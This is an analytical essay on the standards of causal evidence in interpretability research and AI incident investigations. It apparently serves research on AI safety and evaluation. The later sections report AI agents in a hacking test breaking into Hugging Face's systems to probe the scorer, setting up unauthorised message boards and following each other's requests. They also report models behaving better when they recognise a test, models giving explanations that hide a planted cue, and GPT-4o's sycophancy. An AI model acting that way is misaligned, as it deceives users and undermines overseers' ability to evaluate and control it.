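Interpretability researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that produces it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the usual tests single out one circuit. They trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, the same rule as the hallway light with two switches. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit. For each circuit, they removed all the other neurons and connections and checked whether the circuit still gave the right outputs. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

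They then considered what each neuron in a circuit might be computing, such as "at least one switch is up" or "both switches are up". Each circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 different interpretations on average, which gives about 45,500 explanations of one very simple behaviour.

A more demanding test starts from an algorithm. One way to follow the rule is to check that at least one switch is up and that they are not both up; another is to check whether the first is up alone or the second is up alone. Researchers choose neurons that might hold an intermediate result, copy their activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed this test perfectly. These included matches for both algorithms, so even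 successful interventions did not show which one the network used.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

Some of these numbers probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a connection that hardly matters, much as "a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer" can count as one rival hypothesis or many. The rule also has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so there were few ways to tell the algorithms apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several rules at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four rules. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros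 from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large language models needs to show why, which seems fair.

Preferring the simplest circuit does not solve the problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where two explanations are equally simple because they are mirror images of each other. A better control is to intervene on the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. If a circuit is the whole mechanism, changing those parts should not affect the behaviour. If two separate circuits can each produce the behaviour, neither will pass this test while the other is active, and the correct conclusion is that the network has both.

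Researchers can also report everything that the surviving explanations have in common, without first choosing between them. If every circuit that passes the test contains a certain neuron, they can conclude that the network needs this neuron to produce the behaviour, at least under the test's method of removing the other parts.

### Structure in untrained networks

The dead salmon in that paper's title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for the fact that some would succeed by chance. With 240 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, for example, we should expect about 12 false positives.

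*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the dead salmon experiment with BERT, an early language model. The model had random weights, so it had learned nothing, and it was fed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of its activation patterns still correlated with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple comparisons would remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

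The probe succeeded because a random network's activations still carry information about its input. A review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe therefore detects a property of the text rather than anything the network has learned.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If k out of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the probability of such a high score under the hypothesis that training made no difference is about

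(k + 1) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks does as well, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe is right 78% of the time on the trained network and about 77% of the time on random ones. The probe does much better than guessing, but there is hardly any evidence that training contributed to its success.

Training a probe on randomly shuffled labels shows how well it can do by overfitting, but the random version of BERT could pass that test because its activations contain information about sentiment. Comparing the trained network with random ones rules out the explanation that the information was simply there in the words. Neither control shows that a trained model uses the information.

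Interventions can have the same problem. The paper cites experiments in which methods for finding circuits, and for matching algorithms to networks, produced plausible explanations of random networks. Even in a random network, some components affect the output, and patching will find them. Finding such a component is therefore not evidence of a learned mechanism.

### Activations the model never produces

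A patch combines activations from two runs, and the combination may be one that the model would never produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Imagine that a model's activations consist of two numbers, which always lie inside a circle of radius r around some centre. One run produces the point (r, 0) and another produces (0, r), measured from the centre. A researcher takes the first number from one run and the second from the other, and gets (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

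√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r,

so the patched point is outside the circle, even though both numbers came from real runs.

Whether this matters depends on what the later layers do with the point. If they use only the difference between the two numbers, increasing both by the same amount has no effect. But suppose that r is 1 and a later neuron becomes active only when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. Inside the circle their sum is at most about 1.41, but the patched point has a sum of 2 and activates the neuron. If the neuron happens to push the output in the direction that the researcher predicted, the experiment will seem to confirm her hypothesis, even though the neuron is never active in normal use.

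Grant and colleagues tested three common ways of changing activations in real models. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. They note that some published experiments multiply activations by up to 15, but they do not conclude that the earlier findings are wrong. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty for unnatural activations when they search for the part of a model to intervene on. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the patched activations more natural without making the intervention less accurate.

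The choice of replacement can reverse a conclusion. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, studied a chess-playing language model that does some of its reasoning in lists of numbers instead of words. Replacing these numbers with a single fixed list, or with random noise of similar size, made no detectable difference to how often the model's moves were legal. Removing them altogether did only slight harm. But replacing them with zeros reduced the share of legal moves from 48% to 1%, and from 61% to 9% after further training. The other interventions suggest that the zeros disrupted the model for some reason other than the loss of the numbers' content. Someone who had tried only zeros would probably have concluded that the model depended on that content.

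One way to detect the problem is to measure how unusual a patched activation is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation is from the average relative to how much activations naturally vary. It flags distances above 2 and treats a flagged patch as harmful if it also has a substantial effect on the output. If an activation is a single normally distributed number, about 5% of natural values are that far from the average, but if it consists of 100 such numbers, a typical natural activation is at a distance of about 10. Unless the software adjusts for this, it will flag almost everything. A real cause also has a substantial effect on the output, so a flag is only a reason to check the result.

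*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) has a more convincing control. The paper edited the activations of Google's Gemma 3 to find out where the model's stated confidence in an answer comes from. The edited activations were close to the originals in direction and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. More importantly, the edits were about equally unusual at different positions in the text, but only those at one position had the expected effect. If the edits worked by generally disrupting the model, we would expect effects at the other positions too.

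How much this matters depends on what the researchers want to claim. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics showed that a popular method could activate normally dormant pathways, and its defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer when nobody was editing it, because the dormant pathway played no part in that answer.

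### A planted cause and three failed tests

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for the causal claim that a model's explanation of its own answer depends on what actually caused the answer. The experiment introduces a known cause by stating, before each multiple-choice question, that an expert has chosen a certain option, which is always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When the models were asked to explain the answer, they cited the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. But an explanation can depend on the expert's opinion without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models.

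The standard requires researchers to compare each result with a control that follows the same procedure as closely as possible but no longer singles out the supposed cause. For the main test, the effect had to be clearly different from zero, and the control had to reproduce clearly less than half of it. Eftekharizadeh set these rules before looking at the final test data.

One test looked for a few components that carried most of the expert's influence on the explanation. In an earlier trial with a different cue, 24 of 476 components had recovered 91% of the effect on the answers, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind. For the explanations, the best components did only 1.85 times as well as random ones, short of the required 2, and the effect was also too small compared with its variability. These components might be important for writing any text.

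Another test copied activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained the answer. This changed the model's prediction of the explanation's first word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from a run where the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189. Almost any activations from another run would apparently have had about the same effect, so the first result is little evidence that the activations carried the expert's opinion across.

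In the main test, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that indicated which option the expert had named. These accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between the different cues, so the information was present. Eftekharizadeh then removed the relevant direction and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028. This was greater than the effect of random directions with a similar geometry, and with only that comparison the result would have looked like a success. However, 61% to 76% of the effect was reproduced by directions found in the same way from scrambled labels, which no longer matched the expert's choices.

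A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard in one version of this test, which replaced the direction's value instead of removing it. But the edits along the real direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled directions and about 12 times as large as those along the random ones, so the larger effect may have come from the larger edit. Eftekharizadeh reports both the pass and this problem, and did not change the rules afterwards.

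The failures do not show that explanations are independent of the expert's opinion. Eftekharizadeh says only that the tests have "not established" a dependence, because each covers only a few of the possible routes. The expert's statement is still in the prompt when the model generates its explanation, so it could influence the explanation directly, and editing the activations at one later position would not prevent this. Changing the statement must also have some effect on the explanation, because the main test uses that effect as its unit of measurement. How the influence travels and what it consists of remain unknown. The answer stayed fixed while the expert's choice changed, so the explanation may have depended on whether the two disagreed rather than on which option the expert named.

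### When a map and an intervention agree

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) obtained a more positive result with a similar hidden influence. They asked two models, one from Google and one from DeepSeek, to judge people's accounts of moral conflicts, and sometimes added a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek's model and from 76.2% to 72.6% for Google's. The models rarely acknowledged it, with 113 clear mentions in 500 responses from DeepSeek's model and at least 4 in 500 from Google's.

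The researchers kept the text of a response fixed and compared the model's predictions for each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. They then trained a small additional network to edit the activations to turn one set of predictions into the other. By estimating how much each edit contributed, they mapped where the suggestion might be having its effect. This method is more elaborate than an ordinary probe, but it also produces a hypothesis about where the relevant information is, which an intervention can test.

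When Im and colleagues removed edits one at a time, the effects matched the map fairly well, with median correlations of 0.58 for Google's model and 0.68 for DeepSeek's. The size of an edit alone predicted its effect less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the map did more than identify the largest edits. The test was somewhat easy, though, because half of the ten edits in each response were the ones with the highest estimated contributions and the other half were random.

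The additional network might also have changed the predictions through mechanisms that the original model does not use, like the normally silent neuron in the circle example. The researchers therefore patched the original model's own activations at the places that the map had highlighted. These were the words of the question and, more surprisingly, spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks. The patches moved the predictions towards those that the model makes without the suggestion. In one example, the model became more likely to say that the author felt "guilt" and less likely to say "suspicious".

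The agreement between the map and the patches is good evidence because it is unlikely to reflect the researchers' expectations. Few people would have guessed that a suggestion acts partly through blank spaces. The explanation is incomplete, however, since the edits to DeepSeek's model reproduced only 47.8% of the difference that the suggestion made to the predictions. The patches are also better evidence of where the influence passes through the model than of what the activations there represent.

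### Which standards the studies meet

Patching almost perfectly meets Mill's standard for showing that changing certain activations changed the output, because the two runs are identical up to the patch. But researchers usually want to claim more, for instance that the chatbot gives in because it represents the user as an expert. Under Woodward's conditions, an experiment supports this claim only if it changes that representation without affecting the answer in some other way. An edit that also makes the user seem confident doesn't meet this condition, even if the researchers control the activations precisely.

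Mayo's idea of a severe test explains why the controls matter. In the tiny network, passing the test shows that a circuit can produce the behaviour, because most random collections of neurons presumably could not. But it is not a severe test of the claim that the circuit is the only one that can, since 84 others would have given the same result. The experiment on Llama-3.2-3B was a fairly severe test of whether the direction had any effect at all, but not of whether the expert's choice was responsible for that effect.

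On Reiss's account, a successful probe directly supports the hypothesis that the model uses the information, since we would expect information that the model uses to be detectable. But the probe's success provides little warrant for the hypothesis, because information that the model ignores is often just as easy to detect. A Bayesian would make the same point with a likelihood ratio. If a probe succeeds 95% of the time when the model uses the information and 90% of the time when it doesn't, success raises the odds that the model uses the information by less than 6%. Testing with random weights, scrambled labels and edits at other positions is a way to look for indirect support, and adds more to the warrant than a more accurate probe would.

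Im and colleagues located part of a mechanism, but a strict evidential pluralist would also want to know what the activations there do. Better access alone will not meet that demand, because researchers with complete access to the tiny network's mechanism could still describe its workings in thousands of ways.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that strong evidence for a circuit requires showing that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the results hold for new examples. For the chatbot, researchers could look for a component whose clean activations restore the right answers even when the user claims to be an expert, and check that activations from unrelated chats do not have the same effect. If ablating the component in ordinary chats changed nothing, they would still have to rule out self-repair.

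## Whether an explanation found in tests holds in deployment

Suppose tests with edited prompts and activations have established that a user's claim to be an expert causes a chatbot to endorse wrong answers. Should we expect such claims to be correlated with endorsements of wrong answers after the chatbot is released to the public? For a Bayesian, the causal hypothesis is evidence for this correlation because it makes the correlation more probable, but the probability may still not be high.

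Philosophers call an inference from one system to another extrapolation. Social scientists more often ask whether a finding has "external validity", a term that Donald Campbell introduced in 1957. He separated the question of whether a treatment made a difference in a particular experiment (internal validity) from the question of which other populations and settings the effect extends to. Khosrowi notes in *What's successful extrapolation* that the literature has largely treated external validity as a property of study designs or estimates. But the same test can be a good guide to one deployed system and a poor guide to another, so the test's design alone cannot determine whether an explanation holds in deployment.

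### The other conditions a cause needs

Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen in the air. Nancy Cartwright calls such conditions "support factors". A trial can show that a treatment worked in one place, but people who want to use it elsewhere also need to know whether the support factors it relied on are present there.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim of expertise raises the chatbot's error rate from 10% to 40%, but only when the chatbot cannot search the web. When it can, it looks up the answer and makes errors 10% of the time, whatever the user claims. The researchers tested it without web search, but in deployment only one chat in ten lacks it. The average effect of the claim in deployment is then

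0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points.

In the tests, a researcher would need about 30 chats with the claim and 30 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In the deployed system, they would need about 1,800 of each. Other differences between users can also easily hide an effect this small, for instance if experts ask slightly easier questions. The causal hypothesis is still true of the deployed chatbot, but the correlation probably wouldn't be noticeable.

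A researcher who knew about the support factor could have predicted this. But if every test runs without web search, researchers cannot learn from those tests that the absence of web search matters, just as they could not learn from an experiment within Samantha's racist society that the link between her genes and her reading depends on racism.

### Comparing mechanisms

*Models and mechanisms* sets two challenges for any account of extrapolation from animals to humans. It must explain how the inference can be justified when animals and humans differ in ways that matter, and how we can know that an animal is a suitable stand-in when we know little about the human case. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls the second challenge the extrapolator's circle. If we had to study the human mechanism thoroughly before we could trust the animal, we would no longer need the animal.

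Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the system they can study easily, then ask at which stages the other system is likely to differ. A difference at one stage should affect later stages, so researchers need to compare the two systems only at stages after the likely differences.

For the chatbot, the mechanism might be that a claim of expertise produces activations that represent the user as an expert, which lead the chatbot to check its answer less and make an error. Web search would probably affect the checking stage. Researchers could therefore measure whether the deployed chatbot checks its answers less when users claim expertise, without retesting the earlier stages.

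Julian Reiss objects that this requires knowledge that researchers rarely have. Biological mechanisms are hard to work out even in laboratory animals, and Steel admits that the method is of limited use in the social sciences. The method also risks circularity, because the further downstream researchers look, the closer they come to observing the effect itself in the system they wanted to learn about.

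Comparing a tested chatbot with a deployed one is easier in one way than comparing a rat with a human, whose livers differ. The two chatbots can be exact copies, so any difference between the two cases must come from their surroundings, such as instructions, tools, users and other AI agents. Comparing their mechanisms is harder, because even the successful studies of activations have described only fragments of a mechanism. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many of the difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

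### Reiss's case against external validity

Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that the problem is badly posed. If researchers want to know whether a substance causes cancer in humans, they should start with that hypothesis and ask what evidence would establish it. Talk of external validity suggests instead that they must first establish a similar claim about an experimental system and then transfer it.

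He asks why anyone would take this detour, and finds only one sensible answer, which is that the experimental system is easier to learn about reliably. Let q be the probability of the claim about the experimental system after a good study, r the probability that the claim carries over, and p the probability that the best direct study would give to the claim about the system of interest. Reiss says that the detour is worthwhile only if

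r × q > p.

For the indirect route to be worthwhile, q must be more than about 0.82 if r is 0.85 and p is 0.7. No study is perfectly reliable, so r must always be greater than p.

This sum is a little unfair to the detour. A substance may cause cancer in humans even if it is harmless to rats, and the product r × q leaves that possibility out. If its probability is s, the claim about humans has a probability of

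r × q + s × (1 − q).

With s at 0.3, q needs to be only about 0.73. Researchers can also combine the two routes by studying humans directly and running an animal experiment. Reiss is more convincing when he says that researchers should choose which evidence to collect based on their hypothesis about the system of interest.

Reiss still thinks animal experiments are useful. They can suggest a hypothesis, as they did for vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical that researchers found to cause cancer in animals before they had evidence from humans. They can also directly support a hypothesis, given what he calls a bridge principle. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested on animals has caused cancer in at least one species. So if a substance causes cancer in humans, we are entitled to expect a positive result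 in some animal. A positive result supports the hypothesis that the substance causes cancer in humans, but doesn't warrant it, because it doesn't rule out any rival hypotheses.

Animal experiments can also make a hypothesis more specific. Rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed angiosarcoma of the liver, a very rare tumour, and researchers later found the same tumour in exposed humans. Liver cancer has many causes, such as alcohol and hepatitis, that could explain its correlation with almost any chemical, but few of them could explain a cluster of angiosarcomas. Tests of a chatbot could help in the same way. If they show that the chatbot drops a particular warning when users claim expertise, researchers can look for that missing warning in deployed chats, which would have fewer other explanations than a general rise in errors.

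Reiss accepts that animal evidence may sometimes do more. The cancer agency can raise a substance from "possibly" to "probably" carcinogenic when the human evidence is limited but the animal evidence is sufficient. He found such upgrades very rare, and thinks they would need stronger bridge principles, which would let us infer a danger to humans from a danger to animals. But such a principle would be a licence to extrapolate. So he and Steel disagree partly about whether such principles are available yet, and partly about where an inquiry should begin.

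The weaker kind of bridge principle would be useful for AI systems too. Under this principle, whatever causes a behaviour in deployment would also produce it in at least one test before release. If the behaviour appeared in none of the tests, that would be good evidence that it will not appear in deployment.

### Models that recognise tests

Reiss mentions the Hawthorne effect, in which people in an experiment change their behaviour because they are being observed. Language models may do something similar. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where a model represents internally, or states in its output, that it is in a test. If a model breaks rules less often when it recognises a test, the relation between its instructions and its behaviour is not invariant, and tests will underestimate how often it breaks rules in deployment.

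The possible error can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model breaks a rule in 2% of test runs and recognises the test in a share w of them. If it breaks the rule at a rate a when it recognises the test and u when it does not, then

0.02 = w × a + (1 − w) × u.

Since a cannot be negative, u is at most 0.02/(1 − w). If the model recognises 80% of the tests, it may break the rule in up to 10% of cases where it suspects nothing. If it recognises 95%, the limit is 40%, and at 98% the tests set no limit. Even these limits assume that runs where the model does not recognise the test otherwise resemble deployment.

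A model can represent a test without mentioning it, so counting how often it says that it is in a test may not estimate w well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the internal representation causes such remarks. The study steered the activations of Olmo3 and Qwen3 models towards or away from a direction associated with tests, at strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Steering towards that direction raised a judge's average score for how clearly the models voiced awareness of a test, by an amount that depended on the model.

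The study also reports that the largest effect was above zero at every stage of training, including the base model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the largest of many measured effects would usually be above zero even if steering did nothing. For Qwen3-8B, the judge scored nine layers, so with ten nonzero strengths there could be as many as 90 combinations of layer and strength. Strong steering also damaged the models, and at some settings Qwen3-32B returned empty responses.

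A change in what a model writes about tests doesn't establish a change in how well it behaves. To measure the effect on behaviour, researchers would steer the model away from the test-like side and count how often it broke the rule. They would also need to try random changes of the same size, because steering might worsen behaviour just by disrupting the model.

Simply comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it does not would be much less informative, because a far-fetched scenario may make the model more likely to suspect a test and might also change its behaviour directly.

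### GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the updated model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the chatbot's system prompt (its standing instructions) late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version of the model the next day.

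OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their responses with several reward signals and making highly rated responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part".

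The broader of the two causal claims is that the update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The behaviour appeared when OpenAI released the update, and OpenAI reported more balanced responses after withdrawing it, as we would expect if the claim is true. Withdrawing the update was also an intervention, so the reported improvement is evidence against the possibility that ChatGPT had always been sycophantic and users had only started to notice. However, OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement.

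The narrower claim, that the new reward signal was responsible, has some direct support because OpenAI has found that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. But the changes to memory and data could have been responsible instead, or several changes could have combined to produce the effect when none would have been enough alone. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions adjustments to the model's default personality, which could also have contributed. OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by retraining the model with one change left out at a time, but its account reports no such experiment.

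MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* mentions another possible cause, a change in the system prompt that outside observers had noticed. OpenAI wrote that its edit to the prompt on the Sunday was meant to mitigate much of the harm. Even if the edit worked, that would not show that the earlier prompt had caused the problem, just as relief from aspirin does not show that a lack of aspirin causes headaches.

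The weaker bridge principle fails in this case. OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. Each change had also looked beneficial separately, but for the same reason, this does not rule out any of them as a cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI had also run a field experiment in which a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. We would expect that result whether the model had become more helpful or more flattering, so it was hardly any evidence for one over the other. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

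### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler, as PolitiFact documented. xAI blamed a code change that had restored old instructions. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the change was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

xAI then named three lines in the instructions as the main culprits, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. They told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to put engaging users, or matching earlier posts in a thread, ahead of its core values.

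To find the lines, xAI "conducted multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation here would normally mean deleting a line and running the chatbot again on the same posts, which is close to Mill's method of difference. But the quoted passage does not describe any particular deletion, the number of trials, or the rate of offensive replies with or without a line. xAI also attributes part of the trouble to an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, a phrase that does not appear in the three lines xAI lists.

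The missing details matter because the lines may have overlapped or depended on each other. Deleting one line at a time could then miss the effects of all three or make each look like the sole cause, as can happen when patching one component at a time. Only a test of all eight combinations, from no lines present to all three, would fully separate their effects.

Another possible explanation is Grok's training. Before xAI published its account, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute pointed out that xAI had partly trained Grok on posts from X, where misinformation and conspiracy theories are common. Training alone does not easily explain why the trouble started when it did, unless xAI had also just changed the model. But it may well have been a support factor, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can produce hate speech only if the model has learned to write it. Mahadevan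 also thought that a single sentence in the instructions could transform a chatbot's replies. The two explanations are compatible, and the same three lines might do little harm in a model with different training.

xAI wrote that the instructions caused Grok to reinforce leanings that users had already triggered, so users who provoked Grok may also have contributed to its behaviour. A test on ordinary, friendly posts might therefore have revealed no problem with the instructions.

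### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which an agent must retrieve a secret string by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. The attack went far beyond the test, but the agents were being evaluated throughout, so the case is not an example of behaviour in ordinary deployment.

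Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' reasons. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Motives here are the purposes that agents gave in their chains of thought. AI tools labelled them for 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

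| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the first two labels, so the labels hardly separate the two main explanations. When the tools assigned each agent one primary motive, it concerned the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might want records of other attempts to learn how the scorer had judged those attempts.

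What the agents already knew is better evidence against the hypothesis that they were trying to steal answers. They had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal it. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible by the permitted method. They wrote that the scorer would read their records and disqualify a flag obtained any other way, though Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had not set up such a check. An agent that has the answer but expects the scorer to reject it has much more reason to investigate the scorer than to look for an answer key.

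The labels are also limited because all 100 agents had joined the attack. If the agents that stayed out were just as interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain why the others joined. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part. That leaves at most about 50 for comparison, but even a rough comparison would help.

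The agents may also have joined because others were doing so. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it." An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted requests from each other. The investigation's agreed scope did not cover this question. Few agents were labelled as following assignments or helping others, but this does not rule out that explanation, since a chain of thought often omits what influenced the model.

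The investigators could not settle the question by experiment. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, even for its own researchers. With access to the model, the investigators could have told new agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If curiosity about the scorer was the cause, most of those agents should have submitted the flag and left Hugging Face alone.

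Even if the explanation is right, we can't directly infer from it how deployed agents will behave, and most of them have no scorer to deceive. Steel's method suggests comparing the stages of the process in tests and in deployment. A deployed programming agent may also face an impossible task, and its work may have to pass automatic checks before a user accepts it, which could play the same role as the scorer. But it may have no way to reach hundreds of other agents, a support factor that the attack depended on. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since May 2026, so at least that tendency was not limited to this set of test runs.

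The case also shows that evaluation awareness can make a test exaggerate a problem, whereas the usual worry is that it hides one. These agents knew that somebody would score them, and this knowledge gave them a reason to misbehave.

### Grading the explanations

Reiss's grades depend on which rival hypotheses the evidence eliminates, so a broad claim and a narrower one about the same incident can get different grades. The grades below assume that the companies' factual statements are true.

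| Causal claim | Main rivals remaining | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The April update made ChatGPT sycophantic | A separate change to the system prompt | Moderate warrant |
| The new reward signal was responsible | Memory, fresher data, personality adjustments, a combination | Direct support only |
| The restored instructions caused Grok's posts | Other effects of the code change | Moderate warrant |
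| The three named lines were the main culprits | Other lines, or only some of the three | Weak warrant |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer | Search for solutions, imitation of other agents, training to cooperate | Weak warrant |

The broad claims about ChatGPT and Grok are better supported because each company made a change and then reversed it or switched the system off. Neither company published enough for readers to trace the behaviour to one part of the change. A reader who doubts xAI's experiments should lower the grade for the three lines to direct support, since no other evidence singles them out.

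Reiss would let us trust the companies unless we have a specific reason to doubt them. We have one when a company explains its own failure, because some explanations are more convenient for it than others. Blaming old instructions, for example, is more convenient than blaming habits learned in training, because instructions are easier to delete. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is somewhat more credible in this respect, since OpenAI admits in it that managers overruled a warning from expert testers.

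Outsiders could check only parts of these explanations. ChatGPT's users could see its responses, and Grok's posts were public, so the behaviour was not in dispute. But OpenAI held the training runs and reward signals, and xAI held the results of its ablations. xAI did publish the wording of the three lines, so an outsider could try them on a later version of Grok. A different result, though, might come from changes in the model or in the rest of its instructions.

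The Hugging Face investigation went further. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They estimate that these cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. OpenAI chose what to supply and could remove confidential details from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was assessing, which could make a stated motive look more convincing than it was.

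A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive, and wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The experts could then do the experiment with the scorer, and the training data could show whether the agents had learned to follow each other's requests before they saw ExploitGym.
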